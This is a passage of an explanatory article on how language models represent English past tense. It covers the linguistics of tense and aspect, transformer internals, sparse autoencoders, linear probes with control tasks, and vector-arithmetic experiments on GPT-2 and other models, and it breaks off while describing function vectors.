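# How language models represent the past tense

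## What tense is, and what it means for a model to represent it

Tense is the grammatical marking that places an event before, at or after a reference point, usually the moment of speaking. English adds -ed to "walk" to put the walking in the past. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, reproduce this marking well. Given a stretch of text, they compute a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. After "Yesterday the water", a competent model gives "was" a far higher probability than "is".

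The numbers inside the network must therefore differ between that input and "Now the water" in a way that favours one verb over the other. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, have looked for this difference and given it names such as "a past-tense feature". The meaning of such a name depends partly on grammar, where tense is a messier category than it looks, and partly on what the researchers did to the model.

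### Tense, aspect and time

Events happen at particular times, but not every language marks this in its grammar. In their chapter on the past tense for the World Atlas of Language Structures, the linguists Östen Dahl and Viveka Velupillai illustrate the English system with "The temperature is below zero right now" and "The temperature was below zero yesterday at noon". The adverbs give the time more exactly than the verbs do, but English speakers still can't use the present tense with "yesterday". Indonesian has no such restriction, and *air itu dingin* can mean either "the water is cold" or "the water was cold". Of the 222 languages in the sample, 134 mark the difference between past and non-past in their grammar and 88 do not. A few make much finer distinctions within the past than English does. Yagua, spoken in Peru, has five past suffixes, including one for a few hours ago and another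 for the day before.

English often marks past time more than once in a sentence, which makes interpretability harder. "Yesterday" and "was" appear together so often that a pattern of activity that correlates with one usually correlates with the other. To tell which one the pattern tracks, a researcher has to construct sentences that separate them.

Aspect is the grammatical marking of how an event unfolds, for example as ongoing or completed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) distinguishes it from tense with the sentences "Sam was building a house" and "Sam built a house." Both are past, but only the second entails that Sam finished a house. This difference depends on the verb phrase, since "Sam was pushing a cart" does entail "Sam pushed a cart." Some languages mark tense and aspect together. In Quiché, the single prefix *x-* marks an action as both past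 and completed.

The definition of tense includes a "reference point" to account for forms like "had worked". In 1947 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed describing tenses with three times: the time of speech, the time of the event, and a reference time from which the speaker views the event.

| Sentence | Order of the times, earliest first |
|---|---|
| Sam worked. | event and reference together; speech |
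| Sam has worked. | event; reference and speech together |
| Sam had worked. | event; reference; speech |
| Sam will work. | speech; event and reference together |

"Worked", "has worked" and "had worked" all describe an event that happened before the moment of speaking. If part of a model responded to whether an event happened before now, it should respond to all three. If it responded to grammatical tense instead, it should respond to "worked" and "had worked" but not to "has worked", where the verb marked for tense is "has", a present form. Many grammars treat the perfect ("has worked", "had worked") as an aspect, so they classify "had worked" as past in tense and completed in aspect.

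### One form, several functions

Each of the few verb endings in English has more than one use. In "She walked home", "walked" is a past tense. In "She has walked home" it is a participle, and in "She will have walked home by noon tomorrow" the same participle describes an event that has not happened yet. Some irregular verbs have separate forms for the past tense and the participle ("wrote", "written"), while others, such as "put", use one form for both and for the present as well, so "They put the keys here" can be present or past depending on the context. Present forms also have several uses. "The train departs at five tomorrow" is about the future, and "John walks" describes a habit. English has no future ending, only "will", which can also express willingness. For that reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many linguists do not count the future as a pure tense.

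A past form can even appear with "now", as in "If I had a car now, I would be happy". The example is from *Prolegomena to a theory of X-marking* (von Fintel and Iatridou, 2023), where this use is usually called "fake" past. A condition in this form can still turn out to be true. "If you took the 5 pm train, you would get there by midnight" leaves open whether you will take it. When the condition is about the past, English needs a second layer of past marking, as in "If I had had a car back then". Hungarian uses a separate suffix, *-nA*, instead of the fake past. The suffix seems to have no other use, and speakers add ordinary past-tense marking to it only when the condition is about the past.

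Linguists disagree about what the "fake" past tense in phrases like "if I knew the answer" means. Tulling and Cournane, in *The role of “fake” past tense in acquiring counterfactuals*, sort the proposals into two families. On one view, the tense refers to a past time from which events could have gone differently. On the other, it ranges over possible worlds instead of times. The dispute affects how one should score a language model. Suppose some internal component responds equally to "I knew the answer" and "if I knew the answer". The measurement alone won't settle whether the component tracks the past tense correctly in both, as supporters of the first view can say, or tracks something wider than past time, as supporters of the second will say.

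Children also find the fake past hard. In transcripts of English-speaking children, Tulling and Cournane found 40 present-tense errors in 303 wishes with a full clause ("I wish I have a banjo like dis"), and most of the errors came before age four. The children they followed in detail were already using ordinary past tenses productively when they made these errors.

Mandarin Chinese verbs have the same form for yesterday, today and tomorrow, and aspect markers are optional, yet people interpret consistently when things happened. *Temporal Information in Sentences of Mandarin* sets out principles for how they do so and confirms its predictions on six texts. Some linguists dispute calling Mandarin "tenseless", mostly on the evidence of regional varieties. In a model that processes Chinese, a researcher can look for a representation of past time, but hardly for one of a past-tense ending. If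 the same internal pattern responds to English "walked" and to a Chinese verb in a story about last year, that pattern must track more than the English suffix.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. This account follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and uses "Yesterday the water" as the input, with the verb still to come.

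A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; let each of the three words be one token. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector starts off the token's residual stream. Every layer then adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

"Yesterday" can influence what the model computes at "water" only through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. At "water", a head computes a query from the current vector and compares it with a key from every position up to and including "water". The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, say 0.8 for "Yesterday" and 0.1 for each of the other two words. These weights determine how much each position contributes. The head then multiplies the vector at each position by a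 learned matrix, which determines what information moves, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at "water".

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every number in the result (these numbers are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length.

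After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "water" by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product with the column for "was" is the logit, or raw score, of "was". Softmax converts logits to probabilities, and the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "was" has a logit 2.5 higher than "is", it is about 12 times as probable, since e^2.5 ≈ 12.2.

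Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split that 2.5 into shares: perhaps 0.3 from the starting vector of "water", 1.6 from attention heads and 0.6 from feed-forward layers. However, the model normalises the vector before the unembedding, as the equations in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) show, so the shares add up exactly only if researchers treat the scale of that step as fixed.

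In models of this kind, attention heads draw only on the current position and earlier ones. This limits what a researcher can learn about tense from a single verb. Tulling and Cournane quote two sentences from the linguistics literature: "If they went to the market, then they would get milk" and "If they went to the market, then they got milk". "Went" is a fake past in the first sentence and a real past in the second. But the sentences are identical until "would" and "got", so the model's internal vectors are identical up to that point too. A researcher therefore can't distinguish the real past from the fake one by measuring the vectors at "went", however good the model is, unless an earlier sentence has already made clear which is meant.

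### Properties as directions

An activation is the vector a model computes for a token at a given layer. A transformer's design does not reserve one entry of that vector for tense, and single neurons rarely make sense on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this by superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction in the space of activations, and the paper calls these directions features.

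According to the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this, models encode properties as directions, the extent of an activation along a direction gives the strength of the property, and several properties combine by addition. The hypothesis could be false. If activations had only two entries, for example, past-tense contexts could lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and present-tense contexts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two tenses would be distinct, but no straight line would separate them and no single direction would run from present to past.

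Bricken and colleagues think there is significant evidence that networks have interpretable directions, beginning with the classic work on arithmetic with word vectors. They also mention an apparent counterexample from Li and colleagues, a network whose features did not seem to be directions. Nanda and colleagues then found another interpretation of the features under which they were. I read this as support for the hypothesis, but also as a warning that a property can look non-linear when the researcher is looking for the wrong one. For example, a model might have a direction for "same tense as the previous verb" but none for "past".

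A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without any such guess. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions out of many:

activation = bias + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + error

The bias is a vector that stays the same for every input. Each d is a feature's direction, a vector of length one, and each f is that feature's strength on the current token. The autoencoder computes the strengths from the activation and sets any negative result to zero. Training reduces both the squared error and the sum of the strengths, so that most features stay at zero on most tokens.

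A toy case with invented numbers shows the bookkeeping. Let activations have two entries, and let the autoencoder have three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), which is active in past-tense contexts, d₂ = (0, 1), active on liquids, and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), active in questions. The bias is (0.5, 0.2), and the activation at "water" in "Yesterday the water" is (2.6, 1.3). With strengths of 2, 1 and 0 the equation reads:

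(2.6, 1.3) = (0.5, 0.2) + 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (−0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.1)

The last pair is the error, the part of the activation that the features miss. Strengths of 2.75, 0 and 1.25 would leave the same error, but the training penalty favours 2, 1 and 0 because they total 3 rather than 4. When there are more directions than entries, different sets of strengths often fit equally well, and the choice between them depends on the penalty, not the language model. Bricken and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with a layer of 512 neurons, 8 billion activations and a main set of 4,096 features. They take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. People add the label "past tense" separately, after looking at the texts on which a feature is strong.

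### Reading a property, using it, changing it

The benefits of a good decomposition that Bricken and colleagues list include showing that a network has learned a property, showing that it uses the property for a particular output, and changing its behaviour. These call for different experiments, but all of them can use the inputs "Yesterday the water" and "Now the water". The two inputs form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the property under test and match word for word elsewhere. Strictly speaking, they differ in an adverb. Changing the tense in English always requires changing some word, so a minimal pair for tense always leaves a doubt about whether the model responded to the tense or the word.

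To test whether tense can be read from a model's activations, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the activation at "water" is (2.6, 1.3) after "Yesterday" and (0.7, 1.3) after "Now". A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 1.5 sorts them correctly. If it also sorts sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about tense, but this doesn't show whether later layers use it. A probe at the position of "Yesterday" itself would almost certainly succeed, because the activation there starts out as the vector for that word.

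Patching tests whether the model uses information about tense. The researcher runs the model on "Now the water", where "was" gets a probability of, say, 0.05, and replaces the output of one attention head with the output the same head produced on "Yesterday the water". If the probability of "was" rises to 0.45, the head has an effect of 0.40. Repeating this for every head and layer shows which ones carry the difference between the two inputs. A variant that needs less computation estimates the effects from gradients.

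In ablation, the researcher instead removes the head's contribution as the model processes "Yesterday the water", or replaces it with the head's average contribution over many unrelated sentences. If the probability of "was" drops, the output depended on the head. The result is harder to interpret when the probability doesn't drop, because another head may have supplied the same information.

Steering deliberately changes a model's output by changing its activations. Adding 2 × (1, 0) to the activation after "Now" turns (0.7, 1.3) into (2.7, 1.3), and if the direction has the effect its label describes, the model continues "Now the water" with "was". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, treats a predictable shift like this as confirmation that the representation is functional. That conclusion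 seems too strong, because the same survey cites work on patching in which an intervention may activate a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use. Steering could do the same, especially when a strong push moves the activation somewhere no ordinary sentence would. A push that changes the verb as intended may also damage fluency or factual accuracy, so researchers have to check the rest of the text.

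The survey illustrates its methods with subject–verb agreement, comparing "The keys are" with "The keys is". It calls for several results before anyone makes a strong claim: a causal effect, success beyond the original sentence template, and evidence against a simpler explanation from word frequency. For tense, the simpler explanation is that "yesterday" very often appears near "was" in training text, so a model could predict "was" after "Yesterday the water" from that association alone. "If I had a car now" is a more useful test because it combines the past form "had" with "now", a word for the present.

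## Reading tense from activations with simple classifiers

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, too many for researchers to pick a probe's weights by eye, so they learn the weights from examples. They run a language model on sentences whose verbs have known tenses, without changing the model's own weights, and save one layer's activation at each verb. They set aside some of the verbs for testing and fit the probe to the rest.

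When there are more than two classes, the probe has a row of weights for each. Multiplying every row by the activation gives one score per class, and the highest score wins. Ridge regression, a common way to fit the weights, minimises this quantity:

sum over training words of ‖Wx − y‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here x is the activation, W is the table of weights, and y is the correct answer, a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. If past is the first of two classes, y is (1, 0) for a past verb. A probe that outputs (0.8, 0.3) gets the class right and adds 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 to the total. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. An exact formula gives the best W, so fitting a probe takes little compute and researchers can repeat the procedure at every layer. They report the probe's accuracy on the words they held out of training.

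### Memorised words

Verb forms in the test set have usually appeared in the training set too, because words like "said" and "walked" occur throughout any English corpus. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore learn something like a dictionary that lists the vector for "said" as past and the vector for "walks" as not past. It could then score very well even if the model's vectors for past forms had nothing in common.

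Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives each word form a random label and keeps that label wherever the form occurs. "Walked" and "sings" might get label A, and "sang" and "walks" label B. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by recognising the word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

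selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a probe gets 95% on tense. If it also gets 90% on the random labels, memorising words could explain nearly all of its success on tense, although low selectivity shows only that the probe was able to memorise. If it gets 40% on the random labels, the vectors must have made tense much easier to learn than arbitrary labels for words.

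Because the control assigns labels to word forms, it can't detect when a probe reads the tense of "put" from traces of a nearby "yesterday". It also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, since traces of the form "walked" can remain in the residual stream up to the last layer even if nothing in between uses them.

### French endings and Chinese context

Li and Wisniewski (2021) addressed the memorisation problem in *Are Neural Networks Extracting Linguistic Properties or Memorizing Training Data?* by comparing two languages. They used multilingual BERT, a transformer that Google trained on Wikipedia in many languages. BERT models learn to fill in missing words, so their attention heads can use the words both before and after a position.

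In French, the verb ending gives the tense, as in *il travaillait*, "he worked". Chinese has no such endings, and its aspect markers are only a rough guide to tense. The particle *le*, which presents an event as completed, usually suggests the past, and *zai*, which presents it as ongoing, usually suggests the present. But *zai* also appears in the Chinese for "When I went to see him, he was working overtime", where the first clause puts everything in the past. Only 2% to 12% of Chinese verbs, depending on the genre, have an aspect marker. Li and Wisniewski reasoned that a model that represents tense abstractly should do well in both languages, while one that has learned only surface patterns should do well in French and badly in Chinese.

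They had no Chinese corpus with tense labels, so they took the labels from French, using a collection of news commentary in both languages. They ran a parser on each French sentence to find the tense of its main verb and gave the Chinese version the same label. This produced 174,347 labelled sentences, of which 67% were present, 27% past and 6% future. Only 16% of the Chinese sentences contained an explicit marker of time.

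On a separate set of French sentences, the parser found the right tense 95% of the time. Most of its errors involved *être* ("to be") plus a participle, which French uses both for some past tenses (*il est arrivé*, "he arrived") and for the present passive (*il est respecté*, "he is respected"). The parser labelled most of these passives "past". These errors probably make French look better than it should in the comparison with Chinese. A classifier that reads French can learn that *est* plus a participle gets the label "past", even when the label is wrong, but the matching Chinese sentence may contain no trace of that construction. The 95% figure also doesn't measure how often a Chinese reader would agree with a label that came through a translation. For example, French writers sometimes narrate past events in the present tense, and the matching Chinese sentence would then get the label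 "present".

Li and Wisniewski trained three classifiers to predict tense. The first was a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, and its input was only a list of cues that they had chosen by hand for Chinese, including aspect particles, adverbs such as "yesterday", modal verbs and the main verb itself. The second was also a support vector machine, but its input was the average of BERT's second-to-last-layer activations over all the words of the sentence. It is a probe in the usual sense because BERT itself was not trained further. For the third, they added an output layer to BERT and trained the whole network. The table gives the share of sentences each classifier got right, followed by its precision averaged over the three tenses. The precision for a tense is the share of a classifier's guesses of that tense that are correct.

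| Classifier | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen cues | 73%, 60% | – |
| Probe on unchanged BERT | 71%, 57% | 82%, 75% |
| BERT with further training | 77%, 68% | 94%, 95% |

The Chinese probe's 71% accuracy is poor, since always answering "present" would be right for about 67% of the sentences. The hand-chosen cues did slightly better. The French probe did better than the Chinese one but was far from perfect, perhaps because averaging over a sentence mixes the main verb with the other verbs. Only further training of the model brought French accuracy close to perfect, and that training changes the representations being tested.

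Li and Wisniewski conclude that BERT more likely memorises shallow patterns than uncovers abstract properties. To support this, they fitted a simple word-sequence model to the training sentences and used the probabilities it gave the test sentences to sort them into thirds, from most to least similar to the training data. Precision fell from 70% in the most similar third to 66% in the least similar for Chinese, and from 96% to 93% for French. This is weak evidence for memorisation. The drop is nearly the same in both languages, so it can't explain the 27-point gap between them. The least similar third also probably holds the longest sentences, since each added word makes a sentence less probable, and long sentences may be harder for other reasons.

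They answer two other objections better. The first is that BERT might know less Chinese than French, but it scored 76.6% and 76.9% in the two languages on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. The second is that the clue to a Chinese sentence's tense might lie in the sentence before, which the classifiers never saw. Adding such context to the hand-chosen cues raised accuracy by only 2%, but this shows only how much a short list of cues can extract from the context, and a human reader would get more from it.

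A deeper problem is that the two tasks test different things. If tense is a grammatical marking, a representation of French tense should track verb endings, and tracking them is not shallow. The Chinese task requires a model to work out when something happened, with French grammar determining the correct answer. The results show that multilingual BERT, a model from 2018, had trouble working out the time of an event from scattered cues in a single sentence, but not that it lacked a general representation of past forms in languages that have them.

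Later work on languages with richer endings had more favourable results. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), Ács and colleagues assembled 247 probing tasks in 42 languages and found that multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa, strongly encode grammatical features of words. The words before the target word contributed more to the classifiers' predictions than the words after it.

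### The same probe on 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in a paper later retitled *Echoes of BERT*, asked whether findings from early models still held for newer ones. They probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Their English data consisted of 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives from GUM, a corpus with grammatical labels. They tried to predict each word's lemma and inflection from its activation. The lemma is the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and predicting it tests whether the activation still identifies the word. The inflection had eight classes: singular and plural for nouns; base, third person and past for verbs; and the three degrees of adjectives.

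Linear probes identified the lemma less accurately in deeper layers. In BERT-Base their accuracy fell from 86% at the start of the network to 51% at the end, and in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a later relative of BERT, it fell from 91% to 31%. Accuracy stayed higher in newer models. It fell from 86% to 75% in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen2.5-7B it rose to 95% a quarter of the way through the network before falling to 78%. Probes for inflection stayed accurate throughout, scoring at least 89% on every English model at all five depths in the main results. On most of these models, their accuracy peaked at about 97% in the early or middle layers.

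A control task should raise doubts about such accuracy, and the control scores change how to interpret it. Li and Subramani report selectivity, which can be subtracted from the accuracy on inflection to get the accuracy on random labels. Each pair in the table gives a linear probe's accuracy on inflection, then its accuracy on random labels.

| Model | Entries per vector | Start | Halfway | End |
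|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 93%, 59% | 98%, 42% | 95%, 34% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 93%, 64% | 97%, 42% | 92%, 36% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 94%, 81% | 96%, 40% | 95%, 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 91%, 87% | 97%, 49% | 96%, 47% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 94%, 93% | 97%, 56% | 95%, 47% |

In the earliest layer of Pythia, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the probe predicted random labels almost as well as real ones. Its 94% accuracy on inflection is therefore almost no evidence of how the vectors are organised. Longer vectors give the probe more weights to memorise with, and across these five models, the random-label score in the earliest layer rises with vector length. Halfway through Pythia's layers, memorising was much harder but inflection was easier to read. This is good evidence that the middle layers arrange words partly by their grammatical form.

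In Pythia, selectivity rose from 0.02 to 0.48 across the layers, while accuracy on inflection barely changed. Almost all of the increase came from a drop in the control score. Like lemma accuracy, the control score falls because the vector identifies the word less clearly. High selectivity in late layers therefore means that the model has kept information about grammatical form but lost some information about the word, not that grammatical form has become clearer.

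Li and Subramani also examined saved copies of Pythia from different points in its training, beginning at step 1. Accuracy on inflection was already high at step 1, when the weights were still almost entirely random. A probe can recognise a word from a random vector as well as from any other, so it can memorise the word's label even if the model has learned nothing. Selectivity, however, grew over training. Anyone who claims that a model "encodes" tense because a probe reaches 95% accuracy should have to account for the high accuracy at step 1.

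### Straight lines and curved ones

A linear probe can find only properties that vary along a direction, so Li and Subramani also trained a small neural network with 64 hidden units, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. It hardly helped with inflection. Halfway up BERT-Base, accuracy rose from 97.7% to 98.3%, but selectivity fell from 0.56 to 0.42 because the more flexible probe was also better at memorising. Accuracy on lemmas rose more, from 67% to 81% at the same depth, but selectivity again fell, from 0.13 to 0.07.

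The pattern has exceptions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the neural probe was more selective than the linear probe for inflection (0.65 against 0.59 halfway through the layers), and in Turkish it sometimes found more information about lemmas. For most models and languages, a linear probe was enough for inflection. That fits the linear representation hypothesis, but it doesn't show that there is a single past-tense direction, because with eight classes and thousands of entries, a linear probe can combine many small differences between vectors into one score.

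### Past forms by themselves

Most of the inflection score has little to do with tense, because telling a plural noun from a past verb requires only that the vector distinguish nouns from verbs. Li and Subramani give separate accuracies for the 1,003 past forms in the English test set, averaged over all layers. Among the 14 models in that breakdown, the linear probe's accuracy ranged from 94.2% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) to 97.3% (the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B), and the neural probe's from 94.3% to 97.5%. In German, the figures for six models ranged from 91% to 98%. A probe that could recognise verbs but not their tense would have labelled most of the past forms "base", the most common verb class, so the probes clearly did separate past from non-past. But the breakdown doesn't include random-label scores, and the average over layers includes the early ones, where memorising was easiest.

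All 17,093 verbs in the English data are labeled as base, third person or past. The participle in "has walked" has no class of its own, so the probe can't show whether the model treats it differently from the past tense in "she walked". That would require separate probes for tense and aspect. A stated limitation is that the study did not examine forms with more than one function, such as English verbs whose infinitive and present look the same. Verbs like "put", whose tense is clear only from context, would be the hardest and most informative test of a probe.

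The Chinese data have no past-tense class. They contain four labels (singular, plural, base and positive), and only three of the 6,324 test words are plurals. A probe can therefore reach the reported 95% just by telling nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. Because these later probes did not test Chinese tense, comparing their 95% with the 71% of Li and Wisniewski does not show that newer models have mastered it.

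How a model splits words into tokens also matters. GPT-2's tokenizer split 42% of the English words into several tokens, while BERT's split 7%. For models that read from left to right, Li and Subramani used the activation at each word's last token. If that token is "ed", the activation starts out as the vector for the ending, so a probe can classify the word as past tense without any further computation by the model. Their results followed the same pattern across tokenizers, which suggests that split endings don't fully explain them.

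### From reading to use

Li and Subramani also tested whether editing the activations would change the probe's predictions. For each inflection, they averaged the activations of the words in that class, subtracted a multiple of the average for the other classes, and added the resulting vector to the activations of 1,000 test words. In most models, the probe's prediction then changed 98% to 100% of the time. The experiment measured only the probe's predictions, so it doesn't show that the vector controls the model's grammar. A probe that separates classes by direction will naturally change its prediction when a large enough vector pushes the activation that way. Li and Subramani note that they did not measure effects on the model's output, and they describe their probe results as correlations.

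Researchers have gone further with grammatical number. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of singular and plural to make verbs agree with their subjects, and that it encodes number for nouns and verbs in separate parts of the activation space. A comparable claim about tense requires changing the activation and checking which verb form the model produces.

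## Turning a present-tense verb into its past form by adding a vector

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, tried this kind of change on GPT2-Medium, an older open model with 24 layers. They took a vector that the model produced while giving the past form of one verb and inserted it while the model was processing other verbs. This made the past forms of those verbs more likely, but seldom by enough to become the model's first choice.

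### Arithmetic with word vectors

The idea is older than the transformer. Word2Vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Its best-known result, which *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts, is that the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". If the step from "walk" to "walked" matches the step from "jump" to "jumped", the same arithmetic works for tense:

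walked − walk + jump ≈ jumped

Suppose that word vectors have two entries, one for which verb it is and one for its tense:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| walk | (1, −1) |
| walked | (1, 1) |
| jump | (−1, −1) |
| jumped | (−1, 1) |

Subtracting the vector for "walk" from the vector for "walked" leaves (0, 2), and adding that to the vector for "jump" gives (−1, 1), the vector for "jumped". With vectors from a real model, the match is only approximate.

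Merullo and colleagues asked whether a transformer turns a present-tense verb into its past form by adding a roughly constant vector. It might not need to, since its vectors change with the context and from layer to layer.

### Finding the layer where the past form appears

Their prompts gave one example and then a new verb, as in "Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I", where the correct next word is "abolished". The 1,567 verbs came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Merullo and colleagues had removed every verb whose present and past forms begin with the same token, so that the first predicted token would always distinguish the two forms.

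In early decoding, also known as the logit lens, researchers apply the unembedding matrix after every layer, not just the last, to see which word the model would output if it stopped there. On these prompts, the present form typically became the top word first, and then the past form abruptly replaced it. In another task, naming capital cities, one example had "Poland" as the top word through layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The pattern appeared in GPT-2 models of several sizes, in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and in the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. A feed-forward layer usually made the switch, about two thirds of the way through the network.

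The toy vectors show how adding one vector can change the output from "walk" to "walked". In this example, they are also the columns of the unembedding matrix, and the residual stream starts at (2, −1). The logit of "walk" is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, and the logit of "walked" is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, so "walk" has the higher logit. A feed-forward layer then adds (0, 3), which changes the stream to (2, 2). The logit of "walk" falls to 0, and the logit of "walked" rises to 4.

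In a different text the stream might be (−2, −1), which gives "jump" a logit of 3 and "jumped" a logit of 1. Adding the same (0, 3) produces (−2, 2), which gives "jump" a logit of 0 and "jumped" a logit of 4. The update works for both verbs because it has no information about which verb is used. A weaker update of (0, 0.5) would narrow the gap between "jump" and "jumped" from 2 to 1, but "jump" would still have the higher logit.

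### Inserting the update elsewhere

Merullo and colleagues saved the feed-forward output from a single past-tense prompt and called it o_past. To test it, they needed a prompt that would lead the model to produce a verb without indicating a tense. They repeated three random words and a verb, as in "table mug free jump table mug free jump table mug free", so that the unaltered model would copy "jump". They then replaced the output of the feed-forward layers near the end of GPT2-Medium, usually the last six, with o_past.

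The correct past form became the top prediction for 7.8% of verbs. The success rate was higher for the corresponding vectors for naming capital cities (21.3%) and capitalising words (53.5%). In about a fifth of the past-tense cases, the vector had no real effect. Most of the evidence for o_past is therefore a rise in the correct form's rank, from about seventh to about third for regular verbs. These ranks come from averaging the reciprocals of the individual ranks (1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on), so a few top places can dominate the result. For example, ranks of 1 and 100 average out to about second place.

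The test was hard in that the vector had to overcome a repeated pattern that strongly favours "jump". But the past form already ranked about seventh in the whole vocabulary before the intervention, which made the test easier, since anything that weakened "jump" might have moved "jumped" up. Replacing six feed-forward layers also removes whatever they would have added, and a comparison with the unaltered model can't separate the effect of this removal from the effect of the vector. The capitalisation test has a better comparison. GPT2-Medium gave 4.5% correct answers with the top third of its feed-forward layers removed, 29.5% with the capitalising vector in their place, and 41% when intact. The past-tense result would be more convincing with the same control, or with one that used a random vector of the same length.

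Inserting o_past at only one layer moved the past form up the model's ranking, but not to first place. Any single layer from 18 onward gave roughly the same boost, so the model probably makes the change in several similar steps. In GPT-J the past-tense effect was positive but weaker. GPT-J may use a less general mechanism, or it may just need different settings, since Merullo and colleagues had chosen the layers by hand for GPT2-Medium.

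### When the mechanism does not appear

The switch from one word to the other disappears when the answer is already in the prompt. If an earlier sentence says that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, attention heads can copy "Warsaw", and early decoding shows no "Poland" stage before it. Removing 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM cut its accuracy on a colour-naming task by 73% when it had to capitalise the answer, but by only 17% when it could copy the answer unchanged. It is plausible that the same holds for a prompt that already contains "jumped", but these comparisons tested only colours and capital cities. A later experiment, described in the section on English and Chinese verbs, removes late feed-forward layers from Qwen while it handles tense.

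The mechanism was also missing for relations that are not one-to-one, such as the official language of a country. This is because if adding v to either "Argentina" or "Mexico" gave exactly "Spanish", the two countries would need identical vectors. Present and past forms are mostly one-to-one, although English has doublets such as "learned" and "learnt". But a one-to-one relation doesn't guarantee the mechanism, since the results for noun plurals were mostly negative.

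### One vector for "walked" and "went"

Merullo and colleagues also tried o_past on 128 irregular verbs. The past forms rose from about sixth place to about third, nearly the same as for regular verbs, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes the relation between the tenses similarly for both kinds of verb.

This relates to an old debate about whether people form the past tense by rule. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland built a neural network that learned regular and irregular past forms without explicit rules, and took it as evidence that speakers might not need such rules either. Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with a long list of the network's failures. They argued that speakers add the regular ending by rule and memorise the irregular forms, occasionally extending them to similar-sounding verbs.

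Kirov and Cotterell reopened the question in 2018 with an encoder-decoder network, in which one part processes the sounds of the present form and another produces the past form sound by sound. It learned real verbs almost perfectly and seemed to treat invented verbs much as people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting points. Accuracy on real verbs stayed above 99%, but the correlation with people's choices for invented regular forms varied from 0.15 to 0.56. Even when they treated 50 networks as 50 speakers and pooled the results, the networks overproduced irregular forms. For the invented verb "chind", for example, people favoured the past form "chind", while the networks favoured "chound". An older model with explicit rules matched the human data best on six of eight measures.

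The result for o_past does little to settle this dispute, because people and encoder-decoder networks have to build a form, while GPT-2 chooses among existing tokens. If "walked" is a single token, its vector doesn't show that it ends in "-ed", and the model has to learn its link to "walk" from how people use the two words, just as with "went" and "go". A rule would be simplest where the tokenizer splits a past form into the verb and "ed", since the model can then write the verb followed by the ending, but the filter on the verb list removed those cases. An invented verb would be a better test, but its past form has no token of its own for o_past to promote.

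### Vectors that carry a task

Later in 2023, Todd, Li and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors that set off the same conversion from an earlier point in the network. Their prompts listed ten pairs, such as "go" and "went", followed by a new verb. They recorded what each attention head added at the final token and averaged it over 100 such prompts. To find the heads that mattered, they patched each head's average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For GPT-J they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. The sum of those heads' averages for the past-tense prompts is the function vector for that task:

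function vector = average output of head 1 + … + average output of head 10

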